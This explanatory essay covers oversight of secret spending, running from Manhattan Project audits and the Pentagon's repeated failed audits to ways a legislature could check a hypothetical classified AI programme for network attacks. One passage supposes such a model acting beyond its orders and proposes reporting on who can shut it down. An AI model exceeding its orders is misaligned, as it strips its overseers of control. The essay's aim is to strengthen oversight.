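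The Manhattan Project's size eventually drew attention in Congress. By February 1945 the project employed 120,000 people, and members were hearing rumours of waste from their constituents. Senator Harry Truman's committee on wartime spending had wanted to visit the site in Washington State, but the War Department refused. Albert Engel, a Republican congressman who paid for his own inspections of military sites, demanded to see the one in Tennessee.

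On 24 February Patterson met Engel and two other congressmen and told them that he did not know the nature of the project himself. Engel threatened to demand an investigation, and the other two suggested showing Engel how much had been spent on land, roads, housing and factories. Patterson recommended doing so because he thought it would satisfy Engel "for the time being". After Roosevelt died, President Truman let Engel and several colleagues visit the Tennessee site. They had got further than most of Congress by asking an ordinary question about wasted money, but only a few months before the bomb was ready.

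The Army also employed staff to audit contractors' bills, and GAO placed its own auditors at the project's sites. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later quoted the Comptroller General as telling senators in 1946 that the spending had been remarkably clean. Edmondson warns readers to treat some of Groves's claims with caution. Even if this one was fair, the auditors checked payments, not whether the work was safe. When the Army tested the first bomb in July 1945, it did not warn people living nearby about the fallout.

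In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the wartime economy, warned Roosevelt that the project had cost almost $2 billion without any assurance that it would work. He suggested an outside review by a few scientists who had no part in it. Stimson dismissed the idea and showed Roosevelt a list of the eminent scientists already working on the bomb.

### Nine failed audits at the Pentagon

Many American military AI programmes would get their money from the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War. The department has failed all nine department-wide audits since they began in 2018, most recently for fiscal 2026 in a report released on 16 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026).

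Each failure was a disclaimer of opinion, which means the auditors could not get enough evidence to judge whether the accounts were right. Auditors issue an adverse opinion instead when they have enough evidence to conclude that the accounts are seriously wrong. DoW OIG (2026), the department's inspector general, attributed the previous year's disclaimer to this lack of reliable evidence. It also found 26 material weaknesses, which are gaps in financial controls serious enough to let a material error through.

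Some parts of the department have done better. Its chief financial officer, Jules Hurst, told Reuters that 14 of its 25 separately audited units had passed. UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year* counted 12, with four more expected by February 2027. The department says clean opinions will cover more than 56 percent of its assets, but that figure includes opinions auditors have not yet issued, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026). Even if auditors issue them all, about $2.2 trillion of the department's $4.9 trillion in assets will lack a clean opinion.

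A failed audit shows that the department can't prove its accounts are accurate. It doesn't show that anyone stole the money, as IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Urged To Grant Fraud Crackdown Powers* points out, or that the department's weapons don't work. The department runs 149 financial management systems, some with 50-year-old code. Hurst also admitted that records for the F-35 fighter had not matched what was in the field.

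Losing track of processors would be a serious problem for anyone overseeing a military AI programme, because an auditor can't account for all of the programme's computing without knowing how many processors it has. If the department lost track of 1,000 of them for a year, they could supply about 8.8 million GPU hours, roughly what the Apertus team thought a capable developer would realistically need to train the largest Apertus model.

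Much of the missing evidence concerns ordinary property and old software, so secrecy cannot be the main explanation for these failures. Two intelligence agencies, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, are among the units expected to pass by February. Their audit reports are classified, but the department can still announce the results.

Congress requires a clean audit opinion for the whole department for fiscal 2028, and an outside accounting firm will take over the audit from fiscal 2027, according to DoW OIG's *DoW Financial Statement Audit*. GAO reports that the department now puts more weight on finding evidence for its largest balances than on relying on its internal controls. This approach could earn a clean opinion by producing correct year-end accounts, without fixing the everyday checks that would catch an unauthorised AI project during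 the year.

The department's financial officials may also struggle to enforce those checks. In a 30 November report, GAO found no document giving the comptroller power to make the Army, Navy and Air Force follow financial policies, according to IBTimes UK. An oversight board that might have helped had been inactive since September 2025.

### A classified AI programme

Suppose the department starts a special access programme that spends $2 billion a year on models for attacking computer networks. Secrecy would weaken some checks much more than others:

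| Check | What would remain |
| --- | --- |
| Total cost | The four committees see it, or eight legislators if the secretary waives the report |
| Purpose | The annex describes it, while the public sees a vague heading or nothing |
| Audit | Cleared auditors can examine contracts and computer logs, but may not be able to publish |
| Comparison of costs | Auditors know the market price of computing, but have few similar secret sites to compare |
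| Outside experts | They can help only if the programme clears them and lets them in |
| Press and public | They learn almost nothing without a leak |

The cost comparison would be difficult even with full access to the contracts. If the programme paid $3 per GPU hour and an open laboratory paid $2, the programme would spend an extra $200 million on 200 million hours. Guards, shielded buildings and isolated networks might justify the whole difference, or the supplier might be overcharging a customer that can't easily buy elsewhere.

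Legislators' knowledge could be the weakest of the surviving checks. In 2003 the White House briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, about a secret surveillance programme. He wrote to the Vice President that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult his staff, so he felt unable to evaluate or endorse the programme. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, which became public only after newspapers exposed the programme two years later. A legislator told in a secret briefing that a model had passed its safety tests would have much the same difficulty evaluating that claim.

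The public also finds many faults in open models by using them. A secret model would have few users, and most of them would work for the organisation that wanted it to succeed.

### Safety questions attached to the money

Congress can attach conditions to secret funding as well as open funding. For the hypothetical programme, it could withhold $500 million until the department reported which outside team had tested the model, who could shut it down, and every time the model had acted beyond its orders. Rosenbacke and colleagues also see the budget as the best means of influencing military AI, because legislatures already fund these programmes.

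Congress tried something similar with Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme meant to search huge databases for signs of terrorism. Early in 2003 Congress threatened to cut off its money unless officials reported on how it would work and affect privacy. They delivered the report, but Congress still ended the programme later that year. The law that ended it allowed work on some of its tools to continue under a classified annex. The public could no longer follow that work, though journalists later reported that parts of it had moved to the National Security Agency.

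Lawmakers could make this harder by putting the safety questions in the public act and only the answers in the annex. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend classifying the contents of a decision record but never its existence. For some programmes, even the existence of a record would reveal too much. Requiring every defence programme above a certain amount of computing to file a safety report would avoid this problem, because the rule would not identify any of them.

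### Letting a few outsiders in

There are good reasons to keep an AI programme secret. A test report on a model that attacks networks might list unrepaired weaknesses, and a rival could use an account of failed safeguards to steal or misuse the model. Even a budget can help an enemy, because a sudden doubling might show that a method has started to work.

Every outside reviewer is another person who could leak. Suppose 2,000 people work on the programme and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking its secrets in any year. The chance of at least one leak is about 18.1 percent a year, and adding 50 equally trustworthy reviewers would raise it to about 18.5 percent. Reviewers may see more of the programme than most employees do, so the added risk could be larger. It would still be odd to trust 2,000 people who depend on the programme but refuse 50 independent reviewers. The Manhattan Project's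 secrecy kept Congress uninformed but didn't stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, from passing details of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

American nuclear weapons have had some outside review despite their secrecy. The safety board inspects the weapons plants, and in 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists with clearances, led by Sidney Drell, to examine the safety of the weapons themselves. In their published report, they left out secret details but warned that, for some warheads, the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was greater than officials had believed.

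A legislature could set up a permanent group like this for secret AI. It would need its own funding, the right to repeat tests on unreleased models, and direct access to the committees. Its members should include people who can return to a university or another job, because a reviewer whose whole career depends on the department's clearance may hesitate to displease it. If the department withdrew a reviewer's clearance, it should have to explain its reasons to the committees within days.

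The group could publish how many programmes it had reviewed and how many still had unsolved safety problems. Fuller reports could follow after a fixed period unless an official outside the programme agreed to extend the secrecy. Without such a deadline, secrecy can last far longer than the reason for it. According to Statecraft, about a third of the official history of the Manhattan Project was still classified some 80 years later.
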